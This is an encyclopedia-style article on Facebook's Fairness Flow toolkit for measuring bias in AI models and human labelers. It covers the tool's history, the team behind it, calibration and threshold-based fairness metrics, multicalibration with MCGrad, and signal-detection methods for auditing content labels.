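# Fairness Flow, Facebook's internal tool for measuring bias in AI models

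## Where Fairness Flow came from and what Facebook announced in 2018

Fairness Flow is an internal software toolkit that Facebook built to check whether its AI systems work better for some groups of people than for others. The company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, announced the tool on 2 May 2018 at F8, its annual developer conference. *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better*, which Facebook published on 31 March 2021, describes it more fully. Engineers can use the toolkit to check a model, a program that has learned from data to predict something, such as whether a post is spam. They can also use it to check labels, the answers that people (often reviewers) attach to the examples a model learns from.

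### How a good average can hide a bad result

Suppose a spam model judges 10,000 posts, of which people in group A wrote 9,000 and people in group B wrote 1,000. To count the model's mistakes, engineers need a set of answers that they treat as correct, the ground truth. For a judgement like spam, these are usually labels from experts. The model can go wrong in two ways: it can flag a benign post, which is a false positive, or it can miss a spam post, which is a false negative. With some invented figures:

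| | Group A | Group B | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Spam posts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Spam missed (false negatives) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign posts flagged (false positives) | 162 | 270 | 432 |
| Posts judged correctly | 97.2% | 72.0% | 94.7% |

The model is right 94.7% of the time overall, and it catches 90% of the spam in each group. But it flags 2% of group A's benign posts and 30% of group B's, so a benign post from group B is fifteen times as likely to be flagged as one from group A. Overall accuracy stays high because group B wrote only a tenth of the posts. Even if the model had been right about only half of group B's posts, its overall accuracy would have been 92.5%.

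Prevalence, the share of a group's cases that are truly positive, also matters here. In the table it is 10% for both groups. If 300 of group B's 1,000 posts had been spam, a model that never made a mistake would flag 30% of group B's posts and 10% of group A's. Someone who looked only at how often each group got flagged would see a threefold gap and might call it bias, even though every flag was correct.

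Real products have shown the same pattern. *Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation* (Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton, 2019) describes tests that the MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini ran on three commercial facial-analysis systems. The systems identified white men as male 99% of the time, but they misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women more than 20% of the time in one product and 34% of the time in the other two. Turner Lee and her co-authors attribute this largely to training data with too few darker-skinned faces.

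A gap between groups isn't automatically unfair, though. Turner Lee and colleagues keep the word "bias" for outcomes that are systematically worse for one group when no relevant difference between the groups justifies the harm. Software can measure whether outcomes are systematically worse for one group, but people have to argue about whether a relevant difference justifies that. Facebook later described its tool in similar terms. Kloumann and Tannen (2021), in *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone*, call it a diagnostic that cannot resolve fairness concerns on its own.

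People also disagree about which gaps ought to close. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the Facebook AI director whose team went on to develop the tool, described three standards in Weights & Biases' *Joaquin Candela*, a podcast interview. The loosest is a minimum quality of service, which requires the model to work well enough for everybody, even if it works much better for some. If the minimum were 70% accuracy, the spam model above would pass. It would fail the second standard, equality, which requires comparable treatment across groups. Under the third, equity, a group may deserve extra protection because of past disadvantage, even where the error rates already match. Quiñonero Candela thought an AI engineer should raise this choice but leave the decision to policy experts, local teams and outsiders.

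### A tool older than its team

The team grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In March 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from their Facebook accounts. According to *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, Karen Hao's 2021 investigation for MIT Technology Review, chief technology officer Mike Schroepfer then asked Quiñonero Candela to start a team to examine the societal impact of Facebook's algorithms. The team began in April 2018 with five people from different parts of the company, who named it the Society and AI Lab (SAIL).

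Quiñonero Candela was an obvious but slightly awkward choice for the job of finding out how Facebook's models affected people, since he had spent six years making such models easier to build. He had created FBLearner Flow, a platform that let engineers with little AI experience train a model and put it to use within days. By mid-2016, engineers had used it to train more than a million models.

One of SAIL's five founding members was Isabel Kloumann, a research scientist from Facebook's core data science team, who brought an early version of a tool for measuring bias in models. SAIL was at most about a month old when Kloumann presented Fairness Flow at F8, and the tool had already been through a first test. The Ringer, reporting from the conference, wrote that Facebook had created it "in the past year". The work therefore very likely began before the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, or at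 least before SAIL existed. The scandal better explains why Facebook set up SAIL, and perhaps why ethics got so much time on the F8 stage, than why someone in data science had started measuring bias.

### The F8 talk and the jobs test

Facebook normally used the second day of F8 for futuristic projects. In 2017 it presented plans for connecting brains to computers. In 2018 Kloumann spoke at length about the ethics of AI during the keynote. She compared building AI systems to raising children, who need a strong set of values, and CNN quoted her as saying that "process checks alone are not enough" without an ethical framework behind them. Facebook's own write-up, *AI at F8 2018* (2018), mentions Fairness Flow in a single sentence. It describes the tool as a way to look for bias once a system is in production, after two earlier safeguards: a diverse workforce at the planning stage, and research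 and privacy reviews during development.

Kloumann said that Facebook had first used the tool on job recommendations, to make sure they "weren't biased against some groups over others". According to Quartz, the team looked at the diversity of the jobs algorithm's training data, then at the quality of its recommendations for men, for women, and for people over and under 40. If the training data includes few older job seekers, the model has had little chance to learn what suits them, and the second check should show that their recommendations are worse.

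Facebook did not say why it started with jobs, but one plausible reason is that US anti-discrimination law already specifies which groups an engineer should consider. Quiñonero Candela gave job recommendations as an example of this in the Weights & Biases interview, naming gender, age, and race or ethnicity as the groups. Federal protection against age discrimination at work starts at 40, which is presumably why the team divided age groups there. The comparisons that Quartz reported did not include race.

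Accounts differ on which jobs system this was. Quartz, citing a Facebook spokesperson, described an algorithm that matched job seekers to companies looking to hire. The Ringer wrote that Facebook first used the tool on its "own internal job board". The first system would affect Facebook's users at large, while the second would mainly affect its own staff. Kloumann's quoted sentence fits either account. Business Standard's *Facebook focuses on making AI fair* (2018) also includes the quote, via the technology site CNET, but doesn't mention an internal board. Quartz's version is likelier because it attributes its description to the company, whereas "internal job board" is The Ringer's paraphrase.

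Facebook did not say whether its test of the jobs algorithm had found evidence of bias or led to any changes, and it released no figures. The announcement establishes that the tool existed and that a team had run it on at least one system. It provides no evidence that the jobs algorithm was fair, and it doesn't show that Fairness Flow could detect an unfair one.

Kloumann also said that Facebook had built Fairness Flow into its internal machine-learning platform (presumably FBLearner Flow) and that "any engineer can plug in to this technology". She said the company was now working to evaluate "the personal and societal implications of every product that we build". A comparison between groups is too narrow to do that, because a system that recommends posts could be equally accurate for men and women, young and old, and still spread falsehoods to all of them.

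The company was more modest elsewhere. Its spokesperson told Quartz that the tool was in early development and that the team was still talking to other internal teams about where else they might use it. Eight months later, Quiñonero Candela (2019), in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, listed Fairness Flow among the new tools Facebook was developing and wrote that it could help check for unintended bias in "certain models".

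### Who helped to build it

A Facebook spokesperson told Quartz that the team had worked with Stanford University, the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility, the Washington think tank the Brookings Institution, and the Better Business Bureau's Institute for Marketplace Trust to develop the tool.

A Brookings spokesperson gave Quartz a different account, saying that Brookings had invited Facebook to a series of roundtables for a forthcoming paper on algorithmic bias but had not worked specifically on the tool. The Institute for Marketplace Trust, which Facebook partly funded, described numerous calls and emails with the company after those roundtables. Facebook replied that insight from the roundtables had informed how it built Fairness Flow.

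The forthcoming paper was by Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton, and Brookings published it in May 2019. It draws on two roundtables where 40 participants from universities, industry and civil society debated how to design algorithms, how to hold their makers to account, and the trade-offs in detecting bias. Flawed training data came up especially often, and the diversity of the training data was one of the two things Facebook examined in the jobs test. This overlap may reflect the influence the company described, but the concern is so common in the field that the team could easily have thought of it independently.

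The same discussions may also explain why Facebook listed the University of Michigan, a third partner. Paul Resnick, who co-wrote the paper with two others, is at Michigan, and the Center for Social Media Responsibility's *New research on best practices and policies to reduce consumer harms* (2019) promotes the paper as partly his. Facebook's list of four partners may therefore reflect, in good part, one set of meetings and the correspondence that followed, rather than four separate collaborations. No public account describes what Stanford contributed. By 2021 Facebook had softened its wording and wrote that it had launched the tool "after consulting with experts" at the four institutions. That wording is more consistent with what Brookings said, and it does not indicate that anyone outside the company tested Fairness Flow or reviewed its results.

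### The meeting of September 2018

SAIL got little money or other resources, even after the F8 talk. Its members hoped to write guidelines for product teams and eventually to become the team that evaluated Facebook's AI projects and stopped the ones that broke the rules. But former employees told Hao that it was hard to win support for work that didn't directly help the company grow. Many of SAIL's ideas stayed academic.

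Hao attributes the change to a political row. On 29 August 2018, with the US midterm elections approaching, Trump and other Republican leaders stepped up their accusations that Facebook, Twitter and Google were biased against conservatives. They claimed that Facebook's moderators suppressed conservative voices more than liberal ones, which Hao says was wrong. A tweet from Trump helped spread the hashtag #StopTheBias. On 20 September Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, met Quiñonero Candela for the first time since SAIL's creation. He wanted to know everything Quiñonero Candela had learned about AI bias and how to get rid of it in content-moderation models. By the end of the meeting, AI bias was the team's top priority.

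Kloumann's tool suited that purpose. The complaint about moderation was that Facebook took down harmless posts from conservatives more often than harmless posts from liberals, which is a claim about false positives. Counting removals can't test that claim because the two groups might break the rules at different rates, which is the prevalence problem again. Testing it requires comparing the errors group by group. SAIL now had the money and staff to extend the tool to content moderation and then to other kinds of model. Kloumann had told the F8 audience four months earlier that any engineer could measure a model for bias, but Hao reports that Facebook was then running thousands of models and had measured almost none of them.

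Hao argues that Facebook made this work a new priority because it served the company's growth. Charges of political bias threatened to drive away conservative users and invite regulation from a Republican government, and Schroepfer expected Congress to pass laws against algorithmic discrimination before long. Rachad Alao, an engineering director who joined in April 2019, told her on the record that the leadership had been "very, very pushy" about scaling the work. The motive for that pressure is harder to establish, since Facebook did not let Hao interview Zuckerberg, and she relies on timing and on what former employees told her. Her explanation also cannot account for the tool's beginnings, because the jobs test came months before #StopTheBias. Facebook denies that it worked on AI bias to protect its growth or in anticipation of regulation. A spokesperson told Hao that the company had built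 the Responsible AI team, into which SAIL merged in 2020, "because it was the right thing to do".

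## How Fairness Flow measures a model

Fairness Flow is a Python library that engineers call from their own programs. According to Facebook's March 2021 description, they give it a set of test cases, each with the model's prediction, the label, the group that the person concerned belongs to (such as a gender or an age band), and a sampling weight. The weight corrects for the way the engineers chose the cases. For example, if a team labeled every post that its model flagged but only one in a hundred of the others, each unflagged post in the test set has to count a hundred times. The engineers also specify the metrics they want and the type of model, such as a classifier or a regression, which predicts a quantity.

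The library splits the cases by group and calculates the model's performance for each one. It can write the figures to a database, so a team can monitor them over time, and it can produce a full report that explains how to interpret them. The report covers statistical confidence (whether a gap between groups might be due to chance) and statistical power (whether the sample was large enough to reveal a real gap). Power matters most for small groups. If a model wrongly flags 5% of a group's benign posts, and the test set includes only 20 of those posts, there is a 36% chance that the test will show no false positives.

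### What the library checks

One of the metrics is the number of examples from each group. Each group needs enough examples for engineers to train and test the model, but the groups don't have to be the same size.

The library also measures how accurately a model classifies or ranks content for each group. A model that ranks job listings can disadvantage a group by putting the listings that suit them near the bottom, even though it makes no yes-or-no decisions.

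Fairness Flow checks separately whether a model systematically over- or underpredicts for a group, because a model can rank a group's cases correctly and still score them all too high or too low. Suppose a spam model gave every post from group B half the correct score. Group B's posts would still be ranked correctly, but none could score above 50%, so a team that removed everything above 60% would never remove any of group B's spam. This model is not calibrated. In a calibrated model, about 30% of the cases with a score of 30% turn out positive, whichever group they come from.

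### The Indian election classifier

The best-documented use of these checks is from India's 2019 general election. Almost a billion people could vote, and Facebook could not hire enough reviewers to read more than a small fraction of their posts. It therefore built a classifier that estimated how likely a post was to discuss political or civic issues, so that reviewers could focus on those posts and look for problems such as lies about the date of the vote. According to the final report of Facebook's civil rights audit (2020), the company used Fairness Flow to check the classifier across languages and regions.

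In the Weights & Biases interview, Quiñonero Candela said that local staff had pointed to caste and religion as the divisions that mattered. Facebook had no data on either, and he thought it dangerous for a company to hold such data, so the team used region and about 15 languages as substitutes. He said the team made sure that each combination of language and region had enough labeled training data, then looked for systematic errors in the labels. Finally, it compared calibration curves, which plot a model's scores against how often posts with those scores are actually positive.

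If the model underpredicted for a language, that language would have had fewer reviewers, because the scores set the order of the queue. Suppose the model gave posts in one language half the score they should have had. A post in that language with a 60% chance of being political would score 30% and wait behind posts in other languages with only a 40% chance. If Facebook also used the scores to estimate how much political content each language had, it would assign that language half the staff it needed. Even with good calibration, a language with more political posts would still get more reviewers, which Quiñonero Candela considered correct.

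The classifier in this example predicted whether a post was political, not whether it was harmful. If a tenth of the political posts in one language were disinformation and a hundredth in another, political posts in both languages would get the same attention even with perfectly calibrated scores, and voters in the first would see more disinformation. Facebook also published no calibration curves or error rates for the classifier, so outsiders can't tell whether the team found or fixed a problem.

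### From the cost of errors to a threshold

The whole calibration curve matters for a review queue. But many models are used to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to remove a post, and someone has to choose the score at which to act. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto et al., 2021) describes how Facebook's fairness team approached these binary classifiers.

They begin with a doctor who is deciding which patients should have chemotherapy. A false positive means needless chemotherapy, and a false negative means an untreated cancer. After consulting experts, the doctor judges that a missed cancer is four times as bad as a needless treatment. This is the cost ratio, c, so here c = 4. If the doctor treats everyone with a risk score of at least t, the total cost is:

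cost(t) = FP(t) + c × FN(t)

FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. To find the cheapest threshold, imagine that the doctor raises t very slightly, so that a few patients, f of them, no longer get treatment. If a share p of those patients have cancer, false positives fall by f × (1 − p) and false negatives rise by f × p. The cost is at its lowest when the saving equals the extra harm:

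f × (1 − p) = c × f × p, which gives p = 1/(1 + c)

With c = 4, the doctor should treat anyone whose chance of having cancer is above 20%. The number of patients at the threshold cancels out, so the answer doesn't depend on how common the cancer is in a group or how the risk is spread within it. (It does require that patients with higher scores really are at higher risk.)

Bakalar and colleagues then divide the patients by sex. Their invented figures are as follows:

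| Chance of cancer | Women without / with cancer | Men without / with cancer | Decision when c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 / 1 | 9 / 1 | Don't treat |
| 17% | 5 / 1 | 10 / 2 | Don't treat |
| 25% | 6 / 2 | 3 / 1 | Treat |
| 50% | 5 / 5 | 3 / 3 | Treat |
| Total | 25 / 9 | 25 / 7 | |

The same 20% threshold is best for both sexes, but the error rates are very different. The doctor misses two of the nine women with cancer (22%) and three of the seven men (43%). The doctor could almost close that gap by no longer treating the women with a 25% risk, which would raise the share of missed cancers among women to 44%. That would spare six women needless chemotherapy but miss two more cancers. Because a missed cancer counts as four times as bad as needless chemotherapy, the change would do more harm than good, and it wouldn't help the men.

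In this example, both kinds of error harm the patient. On a social network, wrongly removing a post hurts the person who wrote it, while missing spam hurts the people who see it. The company has to decide how to weigh the two. If it considers a false positive ten times as bad as a false negative, then c = 0.1, and it should remove a post only when the post is more than 91% likely to be spam. Bakalar and colleagues conclude that if each kind of error does the same harm in every group, the same threshold should apply to all groups.

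### Prevalence at the threshold

The threshold in that rule is a real probability, which may differ from the model's score. VentureBeat reported that at the 2019 F8 conference, Quiñonero Candela gave the example of a model that flags anything scoring above 40%, which is its decision threshold. If posts scoring 40% turn out to be abusive 40% of the time in one language and 55% of the time in another, the model applies different standards to the two languages, even though the decision threshold is the same. Bakalar and colleagues call the real probability at that score the implied threshold.

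Engineers can also use the method in reverse, starting from an implied threshold p and calculating the cost ratio that would justify it, c = (1 − p)/p. In this example, the cost ratio is 1.5 for the first language and about 0.8 for the second. Using these thresholds therefore means treating missed abuse in the first language as nearly twice as serious as in the second. The company can keep the thresholds if it believes that, but otherwise it has found a mistake in them.

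Engineers have to estimate the implied threshold from posts with scores near the cut-off, because hardly any posts score exactly 40%. Simply calculating the share of these posts that violate the rules would give too low an estimate. Violations are rare and low scores are far more common than high ones, so most of the posts would come from below the cut-off. For instance, if 900 posts just below the cut-off violate the rules 60% of the time and 100 posts just above it do so 80% of the time, the average is 62%, although the rate at the cut-off is probably about 70%.

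Bakalar and colleagues fit a straight line to the posts in a window around the cut-off, with the score on one axis and the outcome (violating or benign) on the other. Posts closer to the cut-off get more weight. A post halfway to the edge of the window gets about two-thirds of the weight of one at the cut-off, and a post at the edge gets none. Their estimate, which they call the prevalence at the threshold, is the height of the line at the cut-off. If it differs between two groups by more than chance would explain, the system treats errors that affect one group as more serious than errors that affect the other.

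It is uncertain how much of this was part of Fairness Flow, since the text of *Fairness On The Ground* never names the tool, and Facebook's description of the tool never mentions prevalence at the threshold. Facebook (2021) introduced the paper in a post, *What AI fairness in practice looks like at Facebook*, which stated that the company's Responsible AI team had relied on "these and other approaches" for an initial set of systems. Fairness Flow probably included this measurement or a similar one, though this is an inference. Kloumann and Tannen, who wrote the description of Fairness Flow, are among the paper's 16 authors, as is Quiñonero Candela. The description also defines model bias partly as applying different standards to different groups, which unequal implied thresholds would show, and it mentions "best practice metrics" for binary classifiers.

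### The dispute over equal error rates

Many researchers would object to the 43% in the cancer example. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed that people with the same true outcome should face the same error rates, regardless of group. A man with cancer would then be no more likely to go untreated than a woman with cancer.

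Bakalar and colleagues reject equalizing error rates as a default, partly because it can harm patients. They also point out that in content moderation it usually means being more lenient toward the group that posts more bullying. That makes sense only if bullying by members of that group does less harm, a claim few people would make openly.

They also object that easy cases distort error rates. Suppose a model wrongly removes 20 borderline posts from each of two groups. If one group wrote 1,000 benign posts and the other wrote 10,000, mostly birthday greetings, their false positive rates are 2% and 0.2%. The tenfold gap reflects only how many easy posts each group wrote. Bad actors could exploit this by flooding the platform with obvious harassment that the model always catches. That would lower their group's false negative rate, and a system committed to equal rates would have to be more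 lenient with the rest of their posts.

By this reasoning, the fact that the earlier spam model flagged 2% of one group's benign posts and 30% of another's does not prove a double standard. Engineers would need to look at the posts near the cut-off to check for one.

But equal thresholds can hide a serious failure too. If 10% of a group's posts are bullying and a model can't distinguish them from the rest, it might give every post from that group a score of 10%. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, yet any cut-off above 10% would miss all of the group's bullying. With no posts near the cut-off, the prevalence at the threshold couldn't be measured, but the false negative rate of 100% would show the failure. Hardt and his co-authors also argued that requiring a company to equalize error rates makes bad predictions about a group the company's problem, which gives it a reason to collect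 better data.

The fairness team therefore has strong arguments against making equal error rates a target, but much weaker ones against treating a gap in error rates as a warning. Fairness Flow's separate check of accuracy by group should catch the useless model above. Both sides would then want better data about the group, and would disagree mainly about whether to move the threshold until they have it.

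A harder problem is that the method's results depend on who decides how much each kind of error matters. A company that considered one false positive as bad as a hundred false negatives would remove posts only when it was 99% sure. It would leave nearly all bullying up, yet pass the test as long as it did so for every group. It could also excuse a gap after the fact by saying that errors affecting one group do more harm. This is sometimes true. If the cancer were deadlier in women, the doctor should treat women at a lower risk threshold, even though this would widen the gap in missed cancers. Bakalar and colleagues want companies to make these choices explicitly, with experts and the people affected. That would help, especially if the company wrote down how it weighed the errors before it measured anything, but the method doesn't require it. Facebook has not published the relative weights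 it gave to false positives and false negatives.

In 2019, Quiñonero Candela said in ThePrint's *Facebook wants AI to screen content, but fairness issues remain* that the company wanted to apply the same rules to all content when deciding what to send to reviewers. He acknowledged that treating all groups the same statistically might not satisfy everyone. For example, a word that is offensive when an outsider uses it can be acceptable within the group it describes.

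### Four definitions of fairness

Engineers did not have to use this default. According to Hao, Fairness Flow's documentation listed four definitions of fairness, and engineers could choose the one that best suited their purpose. The two she describes correspond to Quiñonero Candela's standards of equality and minimum quality of service, applied to a model's accuracy. Neither is the same as equal implied thresholds, which may have been one of the two she doesn't describe.

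The documentation did agree with the paper that fairness doesn't require equal outcomes. In a case study on political ideology, the Responsible AI team wrote that if conservatives posted a greater fraction of misinformation, as judged by public consensus, a fair model should flag a greater fraction of their content, and likewise for liberals.

Hao reports that members of the policy team under Joel Kaplan, Facebook's vice president of global public policy, took the opposite view and objected when a misinformation model affected conservatives more than liberals. A former researcher told her that the team had once blocked a medical misinformation detector because it noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied a pattern of such behavior and would not comment on the record about the retraining of misinformation models. Kaplan had not used Fairness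 Flow, and many of the incidents happened before Facebook adopted it. But the company did not enforce its guidelines on which definition of fairness to use, so a team could have applied Kaplan's definition in the tool and received a report that made a useless misinformation detector look fair.

### Investigating a gap

Facebook tells engineers not to conclude from a gap between groups alone that a model is unfair. The model may have had too little training data for one group, the data may have left out something important, or the group may behave in a way the model doesn't capture. Bakalar and colleagues add two other possible causes, which are errors in the information fed to the model and a model that predicts the wrong thing. They illustrate the second with a healthcare algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they needed. African American patients tended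 to incur lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs, and collecting more data of the same kind would not have fixed this.

Facebook suggests ordinary engineering fixes: making the training or test data more representative, examining which features matter, or trying a simpler or more complex model. These can work well. After Buolamwini's tests of facial-analysis systems, IBM trained a new system on more representative data and reportedly cut its error rate for dark-skinned women almost tenfold. When a classifier from Jigsaw, a Google sister company, rated harmless comments as toxic because they contained words like "gay" or "muslim", researchers added neutral sentences with those words to its training data.

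Bakalar and colleagues are wary of methods that build a fairness rule into training so that the gap never appears. They argue that these methods usually make the model worse and hide the underlying cause.

### Multicalibration at Meta

Comparing one set of groups at a time can miss problems where groups overlap. A model might be well calibrated for women and for people over 40 but still underpredict for women over 40, if it overpredicts for younger women and older men. Multicalibration means calibration across many groups at once, including overlapping ones. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that Meta uses to get closer to multicalibration.

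MCGrad adjusts the scores of a finished model. Engineers list the features they care about, such as age and country, and don't have to define any groups. The algorithm then fits decision trees, which repeatedly split the data by those features and the model's score, to find where the scores are too high or too low. It corrects those scores, and because a correction in one place can create an error in another, it repeats the process on the new scores. It stops when the results on held-out data no longer improve. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proved that the corrections shrink toward zero as the rounds continue, but its experiments also confirmed the need to stop early.

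On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced a measure of the worst miscalibration in any group by 56% on average, while the best rival method reduced it by 12%. The gap narrowed to 54% versus 51% when the researchers tested only a short list of groups that they had specified for the rival in advance. Meta now uses MCGrad in hundreds of models. In live tests on 27 of them, it significantly outperformed the existing calibration method on 24. Tax and colleagues report production figures only for overall accuracy and calibration, which don't show how much any particular group of users gained.

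Tools like Fairness Flow need engineers to supply the groups, but Tax and colleagues found that many engineers at Meta struggled to define relevant groups and had no guidelines for doing so. Engineers were also unwilling to accept any loss of performance for better multicalibration. MCGrad avoids both problems, but its automatic correction could leave the cause of a gap unexamined. It also can't supply information that a model lacks, works only for binary classifiers, and can make predictions worse if the data changes after training.

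Tax and colleagues do not present MCGrad as a replacement for Fairness Flow, and *Scaling fair and responsible AI*, the London School of Economics' account of its work with Meta on multicalibration, doesn't mention Fairness Flow. MCGrad and Fairness Flow both compare a model's predictions with its labels, so both depend on the labels being sound. If the people who wrote the labels were harsher on one group, a model that copied them would look perfectly calibrated.

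## How Fairness Flow measures human labelers

Fairness Flow's model tests can't detect bias in the labels themselves. Facebook acknowledged in its 2021 description of the tool that these tests implicitly assume the labels are right.

Some labels are reliable, such as a website's record of whether someone clicked a button. But deciding whether a post is bullying takes judgement, and Quiñonero Candela told ThePrint that reviewers bring "personal opinions and biases" to the job. Their mistakes can also do harm before any model learns from them. In the moderation system that Bakalar and colleagues use as their example, a reviewer's label can remove a post immediately.

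### Comparing labelers with experts

Fairness Flow therefore has a separate test for labels. Experts label a sample of the posts that ordinary labelers have already judged, and the tool treats the experts' answers as the ground truth. These experts are either subject matter specialists at Facebook or experienced labelers. In the bullying example, they decide whether a post breaks the policy as written. The test works only for binary labels, such as violating or benign.

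For each group of authors, the tool calculates the labelers' false positive rate and false negative rate. It also compares the share of posts that labelers marked as violating with the share that experts marked. Facebook warns, as it does for models, that a gap between groups in any of these figures doesn't prove bias. One group may break the rules more often, or its posts may be harder to judge, perhaps because they use more sarcasm or slang.

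Measuring bias instead by how often labelers are right when they flag a post can be misleading. If experts confirm 75% of the flags on one group's posts and only 50% on another's, the labelers seem to be flagging the second group on weaker evidence, but they may be applying the same standard to both. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) illustrates this with police searches. Suppose every white pedestrian has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying a weapon, every black pedestrian has either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can tell which. If they search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, they will find weapons on 75% of the white people they search and 50% of the black people, although they apply the same rule to both. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016)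 found that this problem can also produce misleading results in real data, using records of 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

The fairness team wanted to know how likely a violation had to be before labelers would flag a post. For a model, engineers can estimate this implied threshold from posts that score close to the cut-off. Labelers don't give scores, so engineers can't see which posts the labelers found borderline.

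### Signal detection theory

The team based its solution on signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s and researchers have applied to radar operators, medical diagnosis and child welfare decisions. The theory assumes that a labeler who reads a post forms an overall impression, called the signal, of how much it looks like a violation. If the signal is above the labeler's threshold, t, the labeler marks the post as violating. The theory can describe labelers' behavior even if they aren't aware of any such number.

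Violating posts usually produce stronger signals than benign ones, but their ranges overlap. The theory represents the signals from benign posts as a normal (bell-shaped) curve centered on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The signals from violating posts form a second curve of the same width, centered on a higher number, d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"). The smaller d′ is, the more the curves overlap and the more mistakes even a careful labeler will make.

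The false positive rate (FPR) is the part of the benign curve above t, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the part of the violating curve below t. With both rates known, engineers can work backwards to find the threshold and the separation:

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

Φ⁻¹ gives the value below which a given share of the standard normal distribution lies. For example, 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

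The last step turns the threshold into a probability, which requires the prevalence of violations in the group, φ:

c = ((1 − φ)/φ) × exp(−t·d′ + d′²/2)

implied threshold = 1/(1 + c)

The first part of the formula for c is the number of benign posts per violating post in the whole group. The second part adjusts this for the heights of the two curves at t. So c is the number of benign posts per violating post exactly at the threshold, which is also the cost ratio that would justify the labelers' decisions.

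These formulas come from *Fairness On The Ground*. Facebook describes the tool's method only as based on signal detection theory, but the tool very probably uses these formulas, because *Facebook's five pillars of Responsible AI* (Facebook, 2021) refers readers to *Fairness On The Ground* for how Fairness Flow detects bias in models and labels.

### Three groups of authors

In this constructed example, the same labelers judge posts from three groups:

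| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Prevalence (φ) | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Threshold (t) | 1.28 | 1.64 | 1.28 |
| Separation (d′) | 2.12 | 2.17 | 2.12 |
| Cost ratio (c) | 2.51 | 2.67 | 5.64 |
| Implied threshold | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

For group A, t = Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and d′ = 1.28 − Φ⁻¹(0.2) = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12. The exponential is 0.63. There are four benign posts for every violating one, so c = 4 × 0.63 = 2.51, and the implied threshold is 1/3.51, or about 0.29.

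Labelers flag a post from group A or group B once it is a little under 30% likely to be a violation. The error rates alone might suggest that they are more lenient toward group B, because they wrongly flag half as many benign posts from group B as from group A and miss more of group B's violations. Labelers flag group C's posts when they are only 15% likely to be violations, even though groups A and C have identical error rates.

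The team also needs enough expert labels. If experts label 1,000 posts from each group, only about 100 of group B's will be violations, and the margin of error on its implied threshold will be about seven percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish group A from group C, but not from group B.

Whether group C's result shows unfairness is debatable. The labelers have the same t for groups A and C, so they require equally strong evidence for both. Labelers who didn't know who wrote each post might well produce the same result. The implied thresholds differ because violations are rarer in group C, so a post with the same evidence is less likely to be a violation.

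To raise group C's implied threshold to 29%, the labelers would have to demand more evidence before flagging its members' posts (t = 1.66), and they would miss 32% of its violations instead of 20%. This would spare many benign posts, since the borderline posts they now flag in group C include 5.6 benign ones for every violation, compared with 2.5 in group A. But it would also treat two equally suspicious posts differently because of who wrote them, which is hard to reconcile with Facebook's stated aim of applying the same rules to all content.

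### Where the estimates can go wrong

The method assumes that the two curves are equally wide. Pierson and her co-authors proved that a stronger signal always means a higher probability only if the widths are equal. If the violating curve were wider, it would be higher at both ends, so an extremely weak signal would also point to a violation.

The assumption often fails in psychology experiments. In *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) analyzed 11 datasets in which people judged whether a faint pattern or letter was present. On average, the signals varied about one and a half times as much when something was there. They also showed that d′ depends partly on strictness when the variation is unequal. In one simulated case, an observer who was reluctant to say "yes" had a d′ of 1.33, while an equally perceptive observer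 who said it readily had a d′ of 0.67. If moderation works the same way, a group whose posts labelers flag too readily could look like a group whose posts are hard to judge.

How much this distorts the comparison between groups depends on whether the curves differ in the same way for each group. If the violating curve were one and a half times as wide for all three groups above, the implied thresholds would be 21%, 20% and 11%, so groups A and B would still nearly match and group C would still stand out. But if only group B's were wider, its implied threshold would be 20% while group A's would still be 29%. Engineers who assumed equal widths would find almost no difference between those two groups.

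One pair of error rates isn't enough to work out how wide the curves are. Miyoshi and colleagues got around this by using response times, reasoning that a quick answer usually reflects a stronger impression. Facebook could do the same if it records how long labelers take, although a long post takes time to read even when the answer is obvious.

Bakalar and colleagues also point out that two bell curves can't describe a group whose posts are obviously violating, obviously benign or truly ambiguous. Suppose that group A wrote 1,000 posts, and its members then add 9,000 birthday greetings, all of which labelers correctly leave alone. The false positive rate falls from 10% to 0.8% and the estimated implied threshold falls from 29% to 20%, even though the labelers haven't changed. Easy posts therefore affect the method, though far less than they affect raw error rates. The team knew that more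 complex models could help, but chose the simple one because it was easier to use across many labeling tasks.

A low d′ is also ambiguous. The group's posts might be harder to judge, or the labelers might not understand its dialect, or they might care so little about its members that they rush. Facebook accepts that a low d′ can be evidence that labelers can't label a group's content reliably. A team that looked only for different thresholds would miss this. If labelers made twice as many errors of both kinds on a group with group A's prevalence, d′ would fall from 2.1 to 1.1, but the implied threshold would hardly move, from 29% to 26%. This could be a more serious problem than a different threshold, since both the group's innocent posts and its violations would get worse decisions.

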